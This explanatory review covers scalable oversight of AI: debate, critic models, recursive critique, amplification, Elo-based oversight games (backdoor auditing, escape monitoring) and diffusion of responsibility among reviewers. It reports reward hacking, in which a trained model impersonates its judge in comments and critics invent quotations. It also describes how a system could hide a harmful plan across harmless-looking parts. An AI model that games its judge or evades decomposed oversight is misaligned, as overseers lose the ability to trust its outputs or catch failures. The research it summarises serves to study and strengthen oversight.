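A neutral reviewer has little reason to keep looking at a transcript that seems fine. In the example of the 1,000 transcripts, 95% are sound, so passing a case after a quick read is nearly always correct. Adversarial oversight rewards one party only for exposing failures, which gives that party a reason to keep searching. The accuser must also give a reason for the accusation, such as the line where an agent deleted the data, so that a judge can check it and dismiss the accusation if it is wrong.

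Researchers use the word "debate" for three quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the models do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between advocates | Two models defend opposite answers | A weaker judge, human or AI |
| Critic attached to a reviewer | One model looks for faults in another's answer | The reviewer, after reading the critique |
| Discussion among copies | Several copies of a model answer, read each other's answers and revise their own | The copies, by a vote or by agreeing |

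Copies in a discussion all try to give the right answer, so they are not really adversaries. Experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for one answer.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to oversee AI systems that know more than they do. A basic debate has four steps:

1. The judge receives a question and two possible answers.
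2. Two equally capable models each take one answer.
3. They argue for a fixed number of rounds, replying to each other's points.
4. The judge picks a winner. In training, the winner gains what the loser loses.

The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A model defending a false answer has to make all its supporting claims fit together, while its opponent only has to expose one that doesn't. In recursive debate, the opponent picks a claim to dispute and the debate continues on that claim alone. If an argument has 1,024 steps and each round halves the part in dispute, the judge has only one step to check after ten rounds.

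*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model has written a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function on that input and argues that the value is correct. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A person can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

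### Flaws that neither side can find

Recursive debate fails when both sides know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can locate it. This obfuscated-argument problem appeared in experiments that Barnes described in 2020. Suppose a dishonest model claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The model divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both the model and its opponent can quickly test whether the number is prime, so they know that one of the ten claims is false. But finding the factor could take an impractical amount of computation, and if the opponent picks a range at random, it will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

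In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its claim into subclaims as before, but its opponent, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. This repeats until it reaches a simple question, which a person answers. The prover is rewarded in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it named the direction of the error correctly.

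For the huge number, the estimator can rate the number as almost certainly not prime and give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent, because exactly one range contains a factor and nobody knows which. The prover will usually pick a range without one, where 90% is only ten points too low. If the prover splits that range into ten again, the error falls to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from the confusion it created.

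Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, avoid losing to a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win if it can break its argument into subclaims that it can answer correctly, and if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Stability is measured by ρ. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10.

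When an argument is unstable, the prover can lose even if it is right, but instability does not cause false arguments to win. For oversight, rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a false one.

The guarantee may be hard to use in practice. An honest prover's expected gain is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate with *d* levels below the original claim. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the ten-step chain, which could be a weak training signal. The bound on the estimator's work also grows about eightfold with each subclaim added per level. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original proof's definition of stability. The result is purely mathematical and assumes that the person at the bottom answers correctly.

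Even a protocol that rewards only correct answers leaves other risks. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters could still use the transcript to disclose information they shouldn't.

### Debates before human judges

Early experiments had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. In a 2024 Google DeepMind study, debate had no consistent advantage over asking AI judges directly when the judges had the same information as the debaters. In much of this work, consultancy was also a weak baseline because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

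More recent studies with people are fairly encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten unfamiliar scientific topics and recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about their topic. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

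The debate group started below 50%, so some of its gain could have come from people abandoning a wrong answer and guessing. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 90 judges, too few to distinguish 57.6% from chance. But in a separate part of the study, participants read a debate before discussing it in groups, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. Together, the two results make a real benefit likely.

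Carro and colleagues report their highest accuracy for groups of judges whose votes they weighted by confidence. These groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and most of that rise came from the debate. In the combined data, individual judges were right about 61% of the time after a debate, while groups using a plain majority vote were right 62.5% of the time. Voting therefore added one to four percentage points but took several people's time. Discussion among the judges didn't improve accuracy, which was 62.2%.

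In these experiments, the judges did not know which answer the AI system itself preferred. Real overseers often know, and may look for reasons to agree with it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four questions each about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question a GPT-3.5 model, which was right on three of the four questions. They knew it was usually right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

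People who had read both sides were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%, so accepting its answers would have worked at least as well. But reading both sides improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which matter most for oversight. That finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. Across both groups, people reached the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, and in 20 of those the model had changed its own answer during the conversation.

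In a second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half received a list of points to check, written by the same AI model that had answered the question. They scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. A list of neutral questions is weaker opposition than an argument for the other answer, so this result is better evidence about research advice than about debate.

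### Critics attached to a judge

Critic models have a simpler job than debaters, because they don't have to defend an answer. Studies in 2022 and 2024 found that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also made up problems.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics with five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair wrote an answer, a second copy of it acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic improved the judging in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The table shows one of the three improved pairs and a repeat with a larger judge as strong as the critic. The score weights performance on right and wrong answers equally, and 1 is perfect.

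| What the judge saw | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The answer and its author's defence (consultancy) | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| A full debate with rebuttals | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The critic's benefit came from more than extra computation. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second, independent answer and its own defence, the smaller judge's score rose only from 0.695 to 0.717, which is within the range of chance. In another pair, the second answer lowered the score from 0.694 to 0.638. Rebuttals did not help either, so a single critique is the better choice.

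An organization should also consider using a larger model as the judge, which cut the advantage of full debate over consultancy from 0.140 to 0.033. Some of the original advantage came from a prompt that made the smaller judge too suspicious of correct answers. With a simpler prompt, the advantage was 0.073 for the smaller judge and 0.019 for the larger one, and the 0.019 could be due to chance. The smaller judge with a critique still beat the larger judge alone, but the larger model wrote the critique, so this arrangement isn't necessarily cheaper.

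Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what they said. Adding a critic can make a judge less careful. In one pair where the critic didn't help, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

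In the successful pairs, the judges ended up about as accurate as the critics. An organization that could trust the critic could use its verdict without a judge, but a judge is useful when the critic might be trying to deceive.

### When the critic is paid to win

Critics have a reason to bluff if their reward depends on winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Models trained this way tend to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving their answers, a behavior called reward hacking.

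Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic that was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and largely stayed there. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the model was trained with the real answer key instead of a judge.

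The two-point gain is modest, but avoiding the decline may matter more, because an organization without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall and so would not know when to stop training. The debate version took more training steps to reach its peak, so the comparison did not use equal amounts of training. But more steps would not have helped the version without a critic, because they lowered its accuracy.

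Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end, because conceding reduced its reward. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew so long that it won almost every case, so the researchers imposed limits of 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness.

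One remedy is to reward the critic for persuading the judge of the truth, whichever side that favours. Kenton and colleagues tried this using the answer key, but progress was slow, even though the critic could learn to recognize correct solutions when that was its only task.

### Paying people to find faults

Red-teamers and bounty hunters face similar incentives when an organization pays them per confirmed failure. Suppose a confirmed failure earns $1,000 and writing a report takes $20 worth of the finder's time. A finder who cares only about money will report anything with more than a 2% chance of confirmation. If each report costs the organization $50 to check, reports with a 2% chance cost it an average of $2,500 in checking per confirmed failure, plus the reward.

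The organization could require a $100 deposit and keep it if it rejects the report. With a chance *p* of confirmation, reporting then pays only if

1,000*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 20

which means *p* has to exceed about 11%. The checking cost at the threshold falls to about $460 per confirmed failure. But the deposit also discourages people from reporting subtle failures that the organization's own staff might wrongly reject. AI tools push the other way by making reports nearly free to write, which helps explain the flood of duplicates on the Linux security list.

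Pay also encourages disputes over what counts as a failure. In earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako on a programming benchmark, judges approved 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this to the benchmark, where an automated review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, mostly ambiguous instructions or faulty tests. A debater could therefore truthfully defend a program marked wrong in the answer key. A paid red-teamer and a developer can have the same argument over a vague safety rule. The organization needs a referee whose pay doesn't depend on the outcome, and it should treat repeated disputes as a sign that the rule is unclear.

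Higher pay does not necessarily make people better at finding errors. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues told half the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI model could successfully imitate their questioning strategies, which had no significant effect on accuracy. In the second experiment, a later group could earn $15 per correct answer, but people without the research advice scored 74% with or without that offer. These results are only indirect evidence about red teams because the bonuses did not specifically reward finding faults.

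### Discussion among copies compared with a vote

A discussion is only worth holding if it does better than a simple vote among the same participants, because a vote takes less computation. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two using five copies of a small model on seven tests of mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences.

| Arrangement | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
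|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72% | 62% |
| Vote among five copies, no discussion | 77% | 72% |
| Best form of discussion, followed by a vote | 74% | 70% |

The vote did better with five answers than two rounds of discussion did with 15. For Qwen, the vote's advantage came entirely from the two mathematics tests. On the other five tests, the best form of discussion averaged 70% and the vote 69%, a small gain for three times as many answers.

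Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, discussion leaves each copy's expected accuracy unchanged. Suppose each copy draws its answer from an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for wrong ones. It receives five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. On average, three of the five are right, so the urn ends up with an average of nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. A particular discussion may raise or lower accuracy, but the average stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. The copies also become more alike as they exchange answers, so a later vote has fewer independent opinions to combine.

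The theorem assumes that each copy weighs all answers equally, regardless of the reasons given for them, and that its own belief matches the average of the beliefs it hears. Discussion can help if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. Qwen's average rose to about 82% when the researchers prevented copies from abandoning correct answers, but this requires knowing which answers are correct. Realistic versions, in which copies leaned towards the majority, reached at most 76%, slightly below the plain vote.

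Other work identifies ways to get such an advantage without an answer key. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that discussion improves expected accuracy if the models state their confidence and their confidence tracks correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that training models to critique answers well can have the same effect. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theorem by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat a vote if at least one answer strongly points to the truth. In the healthcare tests described earlier, five debating agents outscored a vote of five.

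Pressure to agree can make a group less accurate. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a true belief and others with a false one, then had panels of three copies read a debate. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where most copies had started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

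When agreement was optional, judges in panels made up of copies of one model gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time if they were the only one holding it, but corrected a wrong answer they alone held only 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, lone judges gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 25.8% of the time. With seven judges in a mixed panel, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different invented personality, so mixing models may not explain all of the benefit.

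Carro and colleagues suggest that the results for identical copies could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The panels test that idea only weakly, because no panel member gained anything by exposing a mistake.

### When both sides share a blind spot

Setting overseers against each other adds information only if one side has something the judge lacks. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that discussion helped more when the initial answers were more likely to include a correct one. Most debaters and critics in these experiments were copies of the same model, so a fact missing from that model would probably never come up.

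In the transcript example, a critic with the same abilities and evidence as the first reviewer would find 8.6 more of the visible failures on average, the same number as a second ordinary reviewer. Both would miss the 15 failures that appear only in the unopened log. The critic's advantage would be fewer false alarms. A second reviewer adds about 45 under the any-flag rule, but if the critic makes the same 45 mistaken accusations and the judge rejects four-fifths of them, nine remain. Giving the critic the log could also expose some of the 15, provided the judge can open it to check.

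Before building a debate system, an organization can test with little effort whether it is likely to catch more failures. It can give the judge and the proposed critic the same planted failures separately, then count how many the critic catches that the judge missed. If there are very few, more rounds of argument are unlikely to help. If there are many, the organization can then test whether the judge, after reading the critiques, accepts those catches and still rejects accusations the organization knows to be false.

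## Overseeing systems stronger than the overseer, level by level

Some failures go uncaught because no available overseer can recognize them. In the 1,000-transcript example, a specialist could catch some of the 15 invisible failures by opening a log. Suppose instead that those 15 are subtle errors in programs that nobody on the staff can follow, even with every record open. Neither a tenth reviewer nor a tier of experts would catch them, because nobody is expert enough. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

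Recursive oversight tries to let people oversee systems stronger than themselves by giving them help from AI systems they have already checked. It assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, but Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a yes-or-no answer may be as hard to judge as to work out, unless it comes with an explanation. A helper's verdict on whether a transcript is sound is a yes-or-no answer, so it is of little use without an explanation.

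### Answering a question in parts

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into sub-questions, gives each to a copy of an AI model, and combines the answers. Training goes through a cycle:

1. The model starts out answering at random, so the person answers easy questions alone.
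2. The model learns to imitate those answers.
3. The person answers slightly harder questions, using copies of the model for the easy parts.
4. The model learns to imitate the combined answers, and the person moves on to harder questions.

If the splitting works, the person with several copies of the model always does somewhat better than one copy alone, so the model always has something to learn. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the copies also inspect the model whenever it changes.

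Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a fixed program did the splitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split messy real tasks.

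In recursive reward modelling, people use their feedback to train a reward model, then use its scores to train an agent. That agent helps them judge the next, more capable agent. Leike and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes fantasy novels. To help people judge the novels, one helper could summarize the plot, another check the grammar and another assess how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so people can train the helpers first.

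The list of jobs has to be exhaustive, because the new agent may do anything with a quality that nobody assesses. If no helper checks for plagiarism, an agent that writes novels could plagiarize and still get excellent scores. Leike and colleagues suggest having a second agent check the list for omissions.

### Failures that appear when the parts are joined

Christiano and colleagues use the choice between two transit designs as an example of a task that people could split up. In a simplified version, an AI system proposes a tram line, and a city official asks three helpers to check it. Each helper reads only part of the proposal.

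| Sub-question | What the helper reads | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the line carry 6,000 passengers an hour? | A tram leaves every 2 minutes with room for 200 | Yes, 30 × 200 = 6,000 |
| Is the cost of the trams right? | 15 trams at $4 million each, $60 million in total | Yes |
| Can a tram make the round trip in an hour? | The route and the speeds | Yes |

All three answers are correct, but the plan doesn't work. With a one-hour round trip, a tram every two minutes requires 30 trams, and the budget pays for 15. The line would carry only 3,000 passengers an hour. Having five helpers vote on each sub-question would not expose this, because no helper made a mistake.

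The official might notice the problem if the helpers report their figures, but not if they only answer yes. A fourth sub-question, whether the budget covers the timetable, would also catch it, but only if someone thinks to ask it. Three parts have only three pairs to compare, while 20 parts have 190. A system trying to hide a harmful plan could also spread it over parts that each look harmless.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found a similar weakness in a real task. They trained GPT-3 to summarize short passages of novels, then to summarize the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book. Getting a judgment or a sample summary from someone who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

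The final summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books, and they often left out important details or missed the broader context. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir, written by a version trained only to imitate people, mentioned a woman called Laura who had breast cancer but didn't explain why she was in the book. That detail presumably mattered in its own passage. Current models can read far more text at once than GPT-3 could, so the 5% figure is out of date, but the problem returns whenever the material is too long for one reader. The layers of summaries do let overseers trace a suspicious sentence back to the original passage.

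### Critiques of critiques

Another proposal is to judge a critique of an answer instead of the answer itself and, if that is still too hard, to judge a critique of the critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this first with 32 university graduates and 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five tests. A first-level critic read two people's answers and reasoning, then gave an answer. A second-level critic also read two first-level critiques.

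One second-level verdict therefore takes five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the verdict itself. The researchers compared such verdicts with votes that took the same amount of work. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Test | One answer | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques of two answers | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
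| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

The second level beat a vote of five answers by 4.5 points on average, which is good evidence that some structure is better than more votes. But it beat a vote of three first-level critiques by only 1.6 points, or one question in 64. Most of the benefit came from the first level. The third level beat the best vote of equal effort by about two questions on each of the two tests that included it.

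Wen and colleagues then had people review outputs from AI models on questions that the models answered better than the people did. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the people were more accurate than the outputs they reviewed. A third level of critique was worse than the second in three of four cases. The researchers had removed every question that a model always got wrong, so the test left out the failures for which recursive critique is most needed.

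When AI models critiqued their own critiques, they rarely did better than their first answers. Given two wrong answers, Qwen2.5 14B found the right answer 1.1% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 13.6%. At the third level, given two wrong critiques, they found it 1.3% and 2.7% of the time. These results suggest shared blind spots, though both models are small and old, and stronger ones may do better.

Training can improve this kind of checking. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to find flaws in mathematical proofs. The verifier could earn full reward for scoring a proof correctly even if it invented the flaws it cited, so they trained a second model to check whether those flaws were real. Training with the second model's feedback raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as judged by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the verifier's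 scores stayed the same.

The extra level made the criticism more truthful but didn't make the verifier better at telling good proofs from bad ones. Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, but it can't reveal unreported flaws. In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs without people. If repeated checks turned up no confirmed flaw, it labelled the proof as fully correct, so the next verifier would be trained to miss any flaw that every check had missed.

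Tests in two 2026 papers fit this pattern. In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, an AI reviewer of scientific papers revised its own criticisms, which reduced serious overcriticism by 7.4 percentage points and barely changed coverage of real issues. A control that used the same amount of computation had more than twice as much overcriticism. In *Cross-Context Review*, a second-level review found ten faulty or missing references after a first review had found 15 other errors. The first reviewer had not checked whether the cited authors were real, so the gain probably came from adding a new check rather than from adding a level.

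A weak overseer can still contribute. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a weaker model raised a stronger model's score on one test from 71.7% to 75.0%, although poor critiques could cancel the gain. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires every critique to include something a limited checker can verify, such as a counterexample or a failing test. Critics may also object that an answer leaves out too many steps to check within the budget. An organization that accepts this objection can reject work it doesn't understand, but it will also reject some good work.

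### Scoring the overseer and the overseen

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. Each model received two Elo scores per game, as in chess, one for overseeing and one for being overseen. If *d* is the overseen model's score minus the overseer's, then

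chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

An overseer with an equal score wins half the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

The researchers then related these scores to general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a line with three pieces, with skill flat while a model is too weak to play at all, rising steadily with general ability, and flat again once the model plays as well as anyone can. A simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. For the oversight games, they fitted only as many of the three pieces as the data supported.

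| Game | The overseer's task | Whose skill rose with general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players identify a hidden enemy by discussion | Both, the overseers' faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true side of an argument | The judge's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden fault in a program | Both, the overseen model's faster | 10.0% |
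| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI system from escaping in a role-play | The monitor's | 9.4% |

The success rates are for the best number of levels in each game. Debate's rate of 51.7% is much higher than the others, but it amounts to almost no oversight because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

The 400-point gap is also larger than any the researchers observed. Their 14 models, none newer than early 2025, spanned only 274 points, so the rates assume that the fitted lines stay straight beyond that range. The result for Backdoor Code is less alarming than its slope suggests, because stronger models produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no more likely to fool the auditor.

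### The best number of levels

The best number of levels balances a smaller gap at each level against more levels that could fail. Suppose that both sides gain one point of skill for each point of general ability. Let *g* be the total gap in ability, *n* the number of levels, and *a* the overseer's advantage when both sides are equally able. The formula used by Engels and colleagues then becomes

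chance that every level succeeds = (1 / (1 + 10^((*g*/*n* − *a*)/400)))ⁿ

The table applies this to a gap of 800 points.

| Levels | Gap at each level | Success of each level, advantage 400 | Success of all levels, advantage 400 | All levels, no advantage | All levels, advantage 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% | 83% |
| 3 | 267 | 68% | 32% | 0.6% | 87% |
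| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% | 88% |
| 5 | 160 | 80% | 33% | 0.2% | 88% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% | 87% |

When the overseer has an advantage of 400, four levels work best, slightly better than five. Even against an equally able system, the overseer wins only 91% of the time, so each added level brings another chance of failure. Beyond a certain point, this added risk outweighs the reduction in risk at the other steps. Without an advantage, one level is best, but it hardly ever works.

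More levels therefore help when the overseer has the easier job at equal ability, and the best number of levels grows with the gap in ability. More levels also help when the overseer's skill rises faster than the overseen system's, because the overseer then has the advantage at later levels. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, it was two at intermediate gaps and one at large ones.

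Making each level easier for the overseer matters more than choosing the right number of levels. Doubling the overseer's advantage from 400 to 800 raises the best result from 33% to 88%. Better records, evidence that a weaker party can check, and specialized training could all increase this advantage.

The formula also doesn't show that adding levels is better than adding overseers. When the strongest system has an advantage of 400, the original overseer has a 9% chance of catching it directly. Four overseers with that chance, working independently under the any-flag rule, would succeed 1 − (10/11)⁴, or 32% of the time, almost the same as four levels. But if the 9% means that weak overseers can all recognize only the same 9% of failures, three more of them would catch nothing more. Before building a chain, an organization should test which is true by giving planted failures to several weak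 overseers.

### Errors that pass from level to level

The most common objection is that errors compound. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly with each extra layer of sub-questions, though their model could learn shortcuts that didn't follow the layers. Leike and colleagues hope that groups of agents, or agents trained to find mistakes, could reduce errors, but they don't settle whether this would work. If errors stay small, one sound agent can help produce the next, and the same argument applies at each later step, as in mathematical induction.

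Models at different levels may also share training data, and therefore blind spots. Engels and colleagues multiply the levels' chances of success as if they were independent, but acknowledge that real levels may affect one another. Shared weaknesses could make the calculation too pessimistic. If four levels with a 76% chance each always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 76% of the time instead of 33%. But in the other 24% of cases, no level would detect a problem, so every check would pass and the organization would trust the final model. Planting failures at each level, and using people or models from different developers at some of them, would help reveal shared blind spots.

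The person at the start of the chain may add little. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who could question a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right, perhaps partly because they asked more about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that combining their judgments was 0.4 points more accurate than using the AI alone.

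The form of the help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence. Likewise, the official in the tram example needs the helpers' figures more than their verdicts.

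Finally, these games differ greatly from real oversight. The models in Wargames described an escape rather than attempting one, and people could often spot the planted backdoors easily. Engels and colleagues reply that others can apply their method to more realistic tests. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has been documented using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. DeepSeek's use of a checker for its proof verifier comes close, but it was part of training and covered only mathematics.

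### Restricting a system that nobody can fully judge

Weak overseers could instead limit what a stronger system does, without having to understand it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several overseers score each action the system proposes, along with a cautious default such as doing nothing. The more an action's scores differ from the default's, the larger its penalty. The system takes the action with the highest value of

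usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ sets the level of caution. If an action has a usefulness of 10 and a penalty of 3, and the default has a usefulness of 4, the system takes the action only while λ is below 2.

After each step, λ rises if the action did harm and falls slightly if it didn't. With a target of 5% harmful actions, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that this keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below the target, even in situations chosen to be as difficult as possible. In a modified test of software repairs, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent's rate of harm close to the target.

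This is a flat arrangement with a better rule for combining the scores, and it avoids the compounding errors of a chain. But the guarantee covers only harm that someone later recognizes. If an action introduces a fault that no one detects, λ falls as though the action had been safe.

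## Making someone responsible for acting on a failure

Catching a failure achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it, which was the step that went wrong in the Hugging Face incident.

Adding overseers can make it less likely that anyone acts on a failure. An overseer who knows that others are checking may check less, or may notice a problem and assume that someone else is dealing with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

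### When more reviewers do less checking

Suppose *n* reviewers share a duty, such as running a final test on a whole system, and each of them does it with probability *q*(*n*). If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them runs the test is

1 − (1 − q(n))ⁿ

If *q* stays the same as the group grows, more reviewers always help. But suppose a lone reviewer runs the test 75% of the time, and a larger group divides the same total effort, so that *q*(*n*) = 0.75/*n*. With two reviewers, each runs the test 37.5% of the time, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.625², or 61%. With five, it is 56%. The chance falls because reviewers sometimes duplicate each other's work, which leaves more cases where the test isn't run at all.

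The table compares this case with three others in which each added reviewer lowers everyone's rate by a fixed amount or proportion.

| Reviewers | Same total effort | Everyone's rate drops by 15 points | Everyone's rate drops by 15% | Everyone's rate drops by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 61% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 58% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
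| 6 | 55% | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 15 | 54% | 0% | 70% | over 99% |

Starting from 75%, a second reviewer is an improvement only if both still run the test more than half the time.

The 15-point version comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Guards may shirk because they can rely on colleagues, each new guard is another possible traitor, and a stronger force may encourage people to take more risks. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data showed how strong these effects were, and that milder assumptions, such as the two on the right of the table, give very different results. Extra guards can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because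 they expected to be outgunned, and they might stay if the force were larger.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's argument that adding guards can backfire. In the simulation, shirking made extra guards inefficient, and the risk of traitors made security decline. Neither the argument nor the simulation measures real guards, so they show only that adding guards could backfire.

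In a 1968 bystander experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom as another student seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person could hear and 31% of those who thought four others could. By the formula above, the chance that at least one person helps is 85%, 86% and 84% for groups of one, two and five, so the victim's chances barely changed even though each person became much less likely to act.

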